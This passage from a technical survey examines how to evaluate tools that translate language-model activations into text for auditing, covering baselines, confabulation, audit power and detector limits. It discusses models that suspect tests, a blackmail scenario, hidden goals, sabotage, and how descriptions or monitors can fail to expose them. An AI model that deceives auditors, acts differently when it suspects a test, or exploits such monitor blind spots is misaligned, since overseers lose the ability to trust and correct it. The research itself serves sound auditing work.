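A measured gain can also be due to chance. If the difference in loss varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, its average over 400 independent cases has a standard error of 0.025 bits. The original gain is 2.8 standard errors above zero, but the remaining 0.01 bits is well within the noise. It would take about 10,000 cases for a gain that small to be two standard errors above zero. Testing many tools makes a large chance gain more likely. The best of 20 useless tools would typically show a gain of about 0.05 bits on these 400 cases, so a tool that researchers picked for its high score needs a second test on new cases.

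Researchers also have to decide how large a gain counts as "above zero". On the hate-speech data, Zhang and colleagues found that the full text of a tweet adds information beyond a list of offensive words if the threshold is 0.01 bits, but not if it is 0.1. If researchers publish both losses and their difference, readers can apply their own threshold.

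## Checking whether the content comes from the target model

A tool can show a positive gain even if its content comes from a verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the target model. If a verbalizer can infer from an activation that the target model is processing text about the United States, it can mention the dollar whether or not the activation contains anything about currency. Shuffling the outputs among cases, as in the previous section, would not expose this, because the remark about the dollar fits its own case better than the others.

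Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. This amounts to comparing a method against a strong baseline that uses both the transcript and the results of querying the model. They tested whether two kinds of verbalizer provide any privileged information.

### Benchmarks that text alone can solve

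Patchscopes takes the target model's activation at one token and inserts it into a second model as that model processes a prompt asking about the activation. It needs no training if the two models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about all of a layer's activations at once. Earlier researchers tested both methods on simple facts. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

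Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model reads the text and the question but receives no activations. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one output for each layer and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any output contained the answer. With Llama 3, LIT beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports and positions but did worse on foods' countries of origin.

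A good score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence of privileged information. LIT may still have reached the same accuracy without recovering the input text, so Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama 3. With all the activations from one layer, this method averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With a single activation, the rebuilt text was poorer, and the method scored well below Patchscopes on some kinds of fact. The activations of a whole layer thus hold enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer from the text and its own knowledge, though the experiment does not show that LIT works this way.

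### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

In those tests the verbalizer and the target model were copies of the same model, so nobody could tell whose knowledge produced the word "dollar". Li and colleagues separated the two by inventing people. They wrote biographies and interviews that gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then trained only the target model on them. They made three versions of the data:

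- In the original version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with each name.
- In the shuffled version, the same attributes are dealt out at random.
- In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are made up.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original version, though the text-only baseline reached 36% by guessing from people's names alone. On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When the verbalizers read activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Both methods scored zero on every attribute in the fantasy version, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target model could answer correctly.

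They then trained the verbalizer on fantasy facts too, using up to ten possible values for each attribute. It could now answer some questions, but it could also answer them when the target model had never seen the fantasy data, where a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The target model's knowledge made no visible difference to the scores. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 when both models had learned the facts and 0.27 when only the verbalizer had, while Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37.

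Some of those hits were probably lucky guesses, since there were so few possible answers. A linear probe on the target's activations also averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have held little that was easy to read. These results all come from models with about 8 billion parameters. Denamganaï cites a contrary result, in which activation oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a target model and that never appeared in its conversations. So some verbalizers can convey privileged information, but an evaluator cannot assume that a given one does.

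### Models as explainers of themselves

A verbalizer that shares the target model's knowledge is hard to test, but it may also be better at explaining the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, first posted in November 2025) compares several models trained to explain one target. Each explainer has to predict the results of experiments on the target model. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from a different input and see whether the target's answer changes. In input ablation, they delete part of the input, such as a hint, and again see whether the answer changes.

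The table shows how often each explainer predicted the result exactly when the target was the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Experiment on the target | Trained copy of the target | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Input ablation | 83% | 58% | 9% |

In another task, explainers described features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of the target scored 76 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Training a copy also took much less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached at least 71% of its final performance on every measure.

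Li, Guo and colleagues describe the advantage as privileged access, but closely related models had it too. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77 on the feature descriptions, the same as the target's own copy. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 at first, but it reached 74 when training began from a mapping that aligned its activations with the target's. An explainer seems to do well when its activations resemble the target's.

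An explainer can succeed more simply on input ablation, where it reads the question and the hint but no activations from the target. A copy of the target can do well because it would respond to the hint in the same way. Its prediction is still informative about the target, and it is useful because of the explainer's own knowledge.

Whether shared knowledge is a problem therefore depends on the question Y. In their auditing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the autoencoder from the model under audit, so its weights already held traces of that model's training documents. It makes little difference whether an answer came from an activation or from the copied weights if the auditor wants to know what the target model has learned. But the source matters a great deal when the question is what the model was doing in one conversation, because the copied weights are the same in every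 conversation.

### What reconstruction training rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the natural language autoencoder behind the blackmail example in two stages. They found that a verbalizer that started as a plain copy of the target model wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The style of the autoencoder's output, and perhaps some of its content, therefore starts out as Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model.

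The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h, the reconstructor turns each into a guess ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is larger when the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller. The reconstructor trains on the same pairs. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to where it began. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

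FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The first stage alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, about half of the final figure.

The reward does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that, in general, a good reconstruction shows only that the text has enough information to recreate the activation.

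Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative with training, though on one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tasks do not show that autoencoders are uniquely useful. They used the tasks to compare one autoencoder with another, and did not compare the scores with those of a model given the transcript.

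Their editing experiments are better evidence that the text is connected to the model's processing. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house". This edit might simply have promoted the word it contained, but another experiment changed the model's behaviour without naming the new answer. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, the model chose odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number. These experiments show that particular words in a description can correspond to something that affects behaviour,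 but not how often they do.

### Why no reconstruction score is enough

Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. Write A for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, so that the rebuilt activation is R(A(h)). Let σ be a relabelling, a rule that swaps texts for other texts in such a way that it can always be undone. Now build a new pair. The new verbalizer writes σ(W) wherever the old one wrote W, and the new reconstructor undoes σ before doing what the old one did. The rebuilt activation is

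R(σ⁻¹(σ(A(h)))) = R(A(h)),

exactly as before. Any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations is therefore the same for both pairs.

A reader's score can change, however. Suppose a reader M judges several accounts of the target model after reading a text, and gives account c the score M(c, W). Let J(M, A) be M's average success at ranking true accounts above false ones when A writes the texts. Define another reader, M_σ, who takes each text W to mean what M would take σ(W) to mean, so that M_σ(c, W) = M(c, σ(W)). When M reads the relabelled text σ(W), it gives every account the same score that M_σ gives after reading W. The two rankings agree in every case, so

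J(M, σ∘A) = J(M_σ, A),

where σ∘A is the relabelled verbalizer. Changing the words has the same effect as changing how the reader interprets them. The reader's success stays the same under every relabelling only if its interpretation of the words makes no difference to its success, which is not true of anyone who learns something by reading.

For example, a verbalizer might write "the model suspects a test" or "the model takes this as real", whichever is true. If it swapped the two sentences and the reconstructor accounted for the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good, but an auditor who read the text would be wrong every time. Because the swap is reversible, the text keeps the same mutual information with the question of whether the model suspects a test. It has less V-information if V contains only predictors that take English at face value.

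The proof shows what is possible, but the autoencoders that training produces may not have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The descriptions therefore probably don't hide a code in their exact wording. These tests would not detect the swap in the example, though, because a false sentence is still false in the same way after it is paraphrased.

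Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a case. They first trained an autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on implausible descriptions, then continued with the usual reinforcement learning. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so training for reconstruction had barely corrected the bad start. Denamganaï cites figures showing that a judge model found only 7.6% of the standard version's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The judge may have been too harsh, but the comparison between the two autoencoders doesn't depend much on that.

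### Confabulation

Some claims in a verbalizer's text are easy to check because they concern the input. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) splits descriptions into single claims and uses a judge model to compare each one with the text that the target model had read. For the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models, the input text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. In one example, the input gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three wrong names.

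The same descriptions were informative. A reader who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. Seeing the description of the right text instead of the matched one raised the log probability of the correct answer, and this advantage grew during training from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4. A description can therefore be wrong in most of its details and still carry information specific to the case. For example, the invented names at least indicate that the text is about someone's real name.

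When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three models, the descriptions contained more false claims and writing faults as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or the measurement method. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

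Part of the reason may be that the reward misses some accurate information. Activations and guesses are both scaled to length 1, so the squared error between an activation h and a guess u is ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach is 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on μ. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. Accurately describing the activation as "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, which provides 1 bit of information, but left and right also average to zero. The lowest error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for providing that information.

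Lek and colleagues therefore developed Flow-NLA, which replaces the reconstructor with one that receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. In the example, knowing that the direction is horizontal now helps, because it rules out upward and downward directions that the noise leaves possible. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

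| Target model | Released autoencoder | Retrained, standard reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction, but most claims were still unsupported.

These percentages measure whether claims agree with the input text, not whether they are true of the model. "The model suspects a test" would count as unsupported if the text never mentioned a test, even if the claim were true. Auditors care most about claims like this, which nobody can check against the text. The high error rate among checkable claims is a reason to give the uncheckable ones little weight without other evidence.

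Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some rules of thumb based on claims about the input. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Recurrence is weaker evidence if the verbalizer tends to report suspicion of a test, because that tendency would affect its output at every token.

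### Telling a true account from a near miss

Denamganaï tested whether an unreliable text could still help an auditor choose between competing accounts of what happened. For each of 96 real user conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example replacing trademark law with copyright law. Other models tried to rank the true account above the false ones, using either the transcript or the autoencoder's description of an activation near the end of the conversation.

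A true account might stand out even to a reader with no evidence, perhaps because the edits sound odd. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the improvement over this floor with the right evidence, divided by the largest improvement possible. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, a judge model that read the descriptions ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals, compared with a floor of 56.3%. The gain is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12%.

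| Evidence | Gain, true account as written | Gain, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Autoencoder's description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% (within noise) |

With Gemma-3-12B as the target, the descriptions produced a gain of about 25%. The logit lens produced at most 7%, and an activation oracle asked to "Describe this text" produced 19%, though its training did not include that request.

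The descriptions were much better for identifying the conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge ranked the right one above 86% of them. This fits the autoencoder's training, which rewards a description for how well it matches one activation, not for ruling out a similar but false account.

The transcript's score is near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge had rejected after reading the transcript. These are also facts about the transcript, so no description can beat an ideal reader of the transcript on them. The low gain from the descriptions is more interesting, and the verbalizer may not be the only cause. The probe did little better, so the single activation may not have held many of the details in an easily readable form.

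Denamganaï also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private language. If so, the reconstructor trained with Qwen's verbalizer should do better on Qwen's descriptions than one trained with Gemma's, but it did not. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but this disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. A private language therefore doesn't explain why both models' descriptions were so poor at exposing false accounts.

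### Whether a hint caused an answer

A tool has the most to offer on processing-level facts, so Denamganaï also built a test around one such fact, whether a hint caused the target model's answer. The model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each prompt includes a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D.

To test whether the hint changed the model's answer, Denamganaï asked each question again without it. If the model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the change. In the comparison cases, the same kind of hint pointed to B, which the model would have chosen anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by a matching answer, so readers could distinguish them only with the run without the hint, which they did not see.

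Denamganaï selected only answer-changing hints that pointed to a wrong option, whereas the comparison hints usually pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the subject could therefore do well by saying the hint had changed the answer whenever its option was wrong, without learning anything about the target model. On one set of questions, this shortcut would rank a random hint-caused case above a random comparison case 82% of the time. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on only the cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option.

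A linear probe showed that the activations held information about whether a hint had caused the model's answer. On two sets of questions, it ranked a hint-caused case above a comparison case 73% and 72% of the time for Qwen, and 87% and 76% for Gemma. But readers of the autoencoder's descriptions gained at most 8% over their floor, and the logit lens and the activation oracle were no better. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They covered only the question and that an answer was due. A judge that read Qwen's transcripts gained more, 17% on the wrong-hint cases, perhaps by guessing which hints would change the model's answer.

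In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found much the same with social pressure. Sood told Qwen and Gemma models that, for example, most people in a survey had chosen option C, and checked whether this changed their answers to opinion questions. A simple word-counting classifier scored at least 0.98 at telling from the descriptions which answer the model gave, where 0.5 is chance. Sood reports scores of only 0.58 to 0.60 for telling whether the pressure had changed the answer. In one condition with Qwen, a probe on the same activations scored 0.86, while the descriptions scored 0.58, no better than the model's answer alone. The descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92 on another dataset, but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, which probably made the task easier.

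Sood then tested whether the training reward favors descriptions that report influence. Sood added a sentence to each description stating, truly or falsely, that the user's opinion had influenced the model. The true sentence did not help the reconstructor any more than the false one. If that holds generally, more training on the same reward won't lead the verbalizer to mention influence.

The probe has an advantage in both experiments because it learns from labelled examples of the exact question, while the autoencoder has to describe whatever is in the activation. The experiments also used small models, and Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one position, so a hint might have appeared at other positions. Still, they show that an auditor should not conclude that information is absent just because the descriptions omit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such an omission even in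 Opus 4.6. When the model wrote openly that it might be in a test, the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

The judge model that reads the outputs can also miss things. Sood planted a unique word in every description from a case where the pressure had worked, then asked a judge model to pick such cases out of pairs. The judge chose correctly 43% of the time for one autoencoder and 70.5% for the other. This is a hard test, because the word had nothing to do with influence. But Sood dropped the judge as a result, since a null result could have meant either that the descriptions contained no relevant information or that the judge had missed it.

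### Controls to run

Each of these controls excludes a different explanation, so a convincing claim usually needs several of them.

| Control | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Give the verbalizer's base model the text and the question, without activations | The input text and general knowledge were enough |
| Replace the output with one from a closely matched case that has a different answer | The output reflects only the topic |
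| Train the target model and the verbalizer on different facts | The verbalizer supplied the facts itself |
| Change the activation and keep the text the same | The output depends only on the text |
| Offer false accounts that differ by one claim, and reword the true one | The reader recognized the theme or the wording |
| Use a reader or reconstructor from outside the trained pair | The pair relies on a private language |
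| Train a probe on the same activations, if the tool finds nothing | The information was missing from the activations |
| Plant a clear statement in some outputs, if the judge finds nothing | The judge overlooked it |
| Run the target model again without the suspected cause | The cause was present but made no difference |

Li and colleagues suggest one more test, which needs no invented facts. An evaluator could collect inputs on which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that answer probably comes from the activations.

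Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to the claim that Opus 4.6 recognizes tests. In the first, they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the descriptions mentioned tests less often or about as often as before. This result cannot separate the two readings of the blackmail example, because a careful reader of the prompts would also find the new ones less like tests. In the second, stronger experiment, they kept the prompts the same and pushed the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. Mentions of tests in the descriptions rose and fell accordingly, even on benchmarks where the model never wrote about being tested. The descriptions therefore respond to something inside the model as well as to the prompt. To learn whether Opus 4.6 held back from blackmail because it suspected a test, an auditor would have to weaken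 that direction in the blackmail scenario and see whether the model's choice changes.

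## From information gained to the chance of catching a problem

Even if a tool's output comes from the target model and improves an observer's predictions, the auditor needs to know how often the tool will help catch a problem. A gain in bits doesn't measure this, because it is an average over all cases, most of which may contain no problem.

### Audit power

Audit power is the probability that an auditor detects a specified property in a model that has it, at a fixed false-alarm rate and budget. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the auditor reports the property in a model that lacks it. The definition fixes this rate because an auditor who flags every model would otherwise have perfect power. The budget is whatever limits the audit, such as the number of queries.

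Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, define power this way for audits that check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. They point out that such an audit may find no evidence because the benchmark is clean or because the audit has little power. Suppose a different audit looks for hidden goals, which 20% of models have, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. If its power is 90%, a model that passes has a 2.5% chance of having a hidden goal. If its power is only 20%, the chance is 17%, not much lower than before the audit.

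Researchers can measure power by planting an effect of known size and counting how often an audit detects it. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for an audit that checks whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on other versions. With 100 questions, the audit never detected advantages of up to ten percentage points, and it detected a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time. The audit's strict rule for declaring an advantage keeps false claims rare but also makes it miss many real advantages.

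The false-alarm rate has to cover every pattern the auditor considered. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method that looks for kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors and uses artificial decoys to judge which patterns are real. In one test, the researchers shuffled the errors so that any pattern the method found was false. With 100 decoys, it found something 22.6% of the time, and 8.4% of the time a finding also passed a check on held-out data. With 1,000 decoys, the rates were 9.8% and 3.7%. An auditor who scans thousands of features for anything suspicious also risks false findings.

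A larger budget of transcripts can reduce power. Suppose a tool raises an alert on 1% of transcripts from models without a hidden behaviour and 20% of transcripts from models with it. The auditor wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With five transcripts, the auditor can flag a model after a single alert, and the power is 67%. With six transcripts, that rule would have a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, so the auditor has to require two alerts, and the power drops to 34%. It takes 11 transcripts to get back above 67%. For this reason, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on detecting services that secretly substitute one model for another, defines the required budget as the smallest one at which power reaches its target and stays at or above it for all larger budgets.

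### When only some transcripts contain a trace

A hidden behaviour may leave traces in only a few transcripts, just as the toy model's activation exposes the hidden bit s only when b = 1. Shihab and colleagues prove a limit on power that covers this situation. Let α be the share of probes that contain a trace, m the number of independent probes and τ the false-alarm rate. Let ρ measure how different a probe with a trace looks from one without (ρ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions). Then

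power ≤ τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

In their audits, a probe is a benchmark question and α is the share of questions that the model saw in training, but the mathematics is the same for transcripts. If ρ = 1, the false-alarm rate is 5% and 1% of transcripts contain a trace, an auditor who reads 100 transcripts can have at most 10% power. With 10,000 transcripts, the limit is about 70%. The smallest detectable share is proportional to 1/√m, so if traces are ten times rarer, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many transcripts.

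A better tool can raise ρ by making the traces easier to recognize, but it can't help with transcripts that contain no traces. Reading the same transcript several times doesn't help much either, because the readings are not independent.

Shihab and colleagues also tested whether auditors could predict power from examples with known answers. They predicted the shape of the power curve well, but a standard formula for the number of probes needed failed in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test gave safer estimates of that number.

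### A limit on the rise in accuracy

Mutual information does limit how much a tool can improve an ideal observer's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues prove this for predicting a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input. Their baseline B consists of the new input, a record of earlier queries and answers, and any explanation the model has given. Write Acc\*(B) for the accuracy of the best possible observer who has B. Their Proposition 2.1 states that

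0 ≤ Acc\*(B,W) − Acc\*(B) ≤ √(½ I(Y;W|B)),

with the information in nats. This limit is half the √(2I) that Anwar and colleagues proved for monitors of written reasoning.

The lower limit holds because an observer can ignore W. For the upper limit, let η be the true probability that Y = 1 given B, and let η′ be the same probability given both B and W. The best observer picks the likelier answer, so with B alone it is right with probability

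max(η, 1 − η) = ½ + |η − ½|.

The same formula with η′ applies once the observer also has W. Writing E for the average over cases, the rise in accuracy is therefore

E[|η′ − ½| − |η − ½|] ≤ E|η′ − η|,

because the distance to ½ cannot grow by more than the probability itself moves.

For a yes-or-no question, |η′ − η| is the total variation distance between the two forecasts, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(½ KL). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using the forecast without W when the one with W is correct. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average of KL over all cases is I(Y;W|B), which gives the bound.

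In the toy model, the activation adds half a bit (0.347 nats) of information for an auditor who doesn't know s, and raises their accuracy from 75% to 100%. The bound on this rise is √(0.347/2) = 0.416, but the actual rise is 0.25. When b = 0 the activation changes nothing, and when b = 1 it moves the auditor's probability from ½ to 0 or 1. Pinsker's inequality raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.29. The last step of the proof adds most of the slack, raising the estimate to 0.416, because it averages these two very different cases inside the square root.

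Because the bound scales with the square root of the information gained, a gain of only 0.01 bits still allows a rise of almost 6 percentage points in the chance of catching a problem. A tiny gain in bits therefore does not prove that a tool is useless.

Missing information also limits accuracy. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains the inequality that sets this limit. For a yes-or-no question, the remaining uncertainty is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads as often as the observer is wrong. The toy model's transcript leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so anyone who has only the transcript must be wrong at least 11% of the time, and the actual error rate is 25%.

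### Information without a rise in accuracy

A tool can add a good deal of information without making any observer more accurate, so the bound does not work in reverse. Suppose 20% of models have a hidden goal, and a tool sorts all models into two equal groups, one where 35% have a hidden goal and one where 5% do. The sorting provides 0.11 bits of information about which models have one. But "no hidden goal" is still the best guess for every model, so accuracy stays at 80%.

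The tool is still useful for an audit. An auditor who flags the riskier group catches 87.5% of the models with hidden goals, at a false-alarm rate of 41%. Random flagging at the same false-alarm rate would catch only 41%. Accuracy counts a missed hidden goal and a false alarm as equally bad, while power at a fixed false-alarm rate measures the two errors separately.

### Observers with limited computation

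The accuracy bound applies only to ideal observers. When the auditor knows that s = 1 in the toy model, the XOR tool adds no mutual information beyond what the transcript provides, so the bound allows no rise in accuracy. Yet the logistic regression that minimizes log loss is 50% accurate without the tool and 100% accurate with it.

No published result seems to replace mutual information in the bound with V-information. The simplest substitution, with V-information under the square root and the best accuracy within V on the left, gives a false bound. The transcript gives the logistic regression zero V-information, so this bound would limit its accuracy to 50%. But an observer who uses the score −½ + a + b, which is positive for every input except 00, and answers 1 whenever it is positive is right on three of the four inputs, or 75%. This observer's log loss is above 1 bit, so V-information,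 which depends only on the minimum log loss, doesn't reflect the higher accuracy.

The bound can also fail even when the observer minimizes log loss. For example, an observer might be limited to giving either of two answers a probability of at most 51%. If both answers are equally likely and the tool is always right, the tool raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. But the V-information is only 0.03 bits, for which the formula would allow a rise of at most 10 percentage points. A valid bound would need a further assumption, for example that the observer's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

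The closest general results are the H-consistency bounds in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). For a restricted set of predictors, they limit how far a predictor's error rate can exceed the lowest in the set, given how far its training loss exceeds the lowest. The bounds include extra terms called minimizability gaps, so a predictor with the lowest loss may not have the lowest error rate. The logistic regression on the transcript, for example, has an error rate of 50% when 25% is possible. These results compare predictors that have the same evidence, so they don't directly limit what a new tool can add.

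In experiments, V-information and accuracy often rise together. Lu and colleagues compared them for networks that detect artificial lesions in brain scans. When the task was to decide whether a lesion was present, V-information had an almost perfectly linear relationship (R² of about 0.99) with the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random scan with a lesion above a random scan without one. With three possible answers, V-information's relationship with accuracy was weaker (R² of about 0.87), and it was weaker still when some answers were much more common than others. In one example, accuracy rose only from 96% to 97% while V-information rose from 0.81 to 0.91. These relationships depend on the task, so an auditor can't use them to convert bits into accuracy for other tasks.

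Researchers can avoid the conversion by measuring the result they care about. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) generalizes V-information by replacing log loss with any score for the observer's decisions. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gain is the increase in the best accuracy that any predictor in V can achieve. For the logistic regression, the XOR tool raises this accuracy from 75% with the transcript alone to 100%.

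### Rare behaviours

Average bits are most misleading when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour is present in 1 case in 1,000, its entropy is only

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 = 0.0114 bits.

No tool can provide more information than this, so even a perfect detector scores barely above the 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues treat as zero in their dataset tests.

An imperfect detector might catch 90% of cases with the behaviour and raise a false alarm on 1% of the others. If 1,000 cases in a million have the behaviour, the detector catches 900 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms among the other 999,000. Only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are correct.

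The next table shows how the same detector scores when the behaviour is more or less common. In every row its power is 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Cases with the behaviour | Entropy (bits) | Information from the detector (bits) | Alarms that are right | Rise in the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 99% | 44.5 points |
| 1 in 5 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 96% | 17 points |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 48% | 0 |
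| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 | 0.0055 | 8% | 0 |

In the last two rows, the behaviour is more likely absent than present even after an alarm. An auditor would therefore be most accurate by ignoring the detector and always answering "no", but would then never catch the behaviour.

A bound on power shows why so little information can be worth so much. Let p be the share of cases with the behaviour, and let D be the total variation distance between the tool's outputs in cases with and without it. No test based on the output can have a power more than D above its false-alarm rate. The tool's outputs over all cases are a mixture of the two distributions, at a distance of (1 − p)D from the outputs with the behaviour and pD from those without it. The mutual information I is the average divergence of the two distributions from this mixture, so applying Pinsker's inequality to each gives

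I ≥ 2p(1 − p)²D² + 2(1 − p)p²D² = 2p(1 − p)D².

Hence

power − τ ≤ D ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))),

with I in nats. When half of all cases have the behaviour, a gain of 0.001 bits means that power exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most 4 percentage points. When only 1 case in 1,000 has it, the same gain allows a difference of up to 59 points.

Conversely, a tool can provide many bits of information while barely helping to catch the problem that matters. Suppose 50% of models have a harmless quirk, 0.1% sabotage their work and the rest have neither. A tool that perfectly identifies the quirk but cannot distinguish saboteurs from ordinary models provides 1 bit, or 99% of the total uncertainty about which of the three groups a model belongs to. But it only rules out sabotage in the models with the quirk, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% it catches only about 2% of saboteurs. A tool that perfectly identifies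 saboteurs and nothing else provides just 0.0114 bits.

Researchers often test on sets where half the cases have the behaviour, because rare cases are hard to collect. This is reasonable for estimating the detection and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on how common the behaviour is as long as the cases of each kind are representative. But the gain in bits does depend on how common the behaviour is. The detector in the table would gain 0.72 bits on a balanced test set, and about 130 times less in use if 1 case in 1,000 has the behaviour.

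Estimating a low false-alarm rate also takes many clean cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 of them, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. If the problem occurs in 1 in 1,000 cases, the rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right, and establishing that takes more than 3,000 clean cases.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be a good first screen. If the auditor checks each alarm with a second test that has the same error rates but independent errors, the chance that a flagged case has the behaviour rises from 8% after one alarm to 89% after both. The power of the combined audit falls to 81%. Two readings from the same verbalizer would not achieve this, because both could contain the same error.

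### Average case and worst case

A measured power is an average over the models in a test set, so it can be high even if the tool always fails on some kinds of model. If a tool detects a behaviour 95% of the time for 19 training methods and never for a twentieth, its average detection rate is still about 90%. A worst-case claim, which gives a minimum power for every model in some class, needs much stronger evidence than an average-case claim, which describes performance on models like those in the test set.

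A test's average detection rate on one group of models with a behaviour may imply little about its rate on another such group. If the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of evidence is D, the detection rates can differ by as much as D. When the distributions hardly overlap, D is close to 1, and the rate for one group puts almost no limit on the rate for the other.

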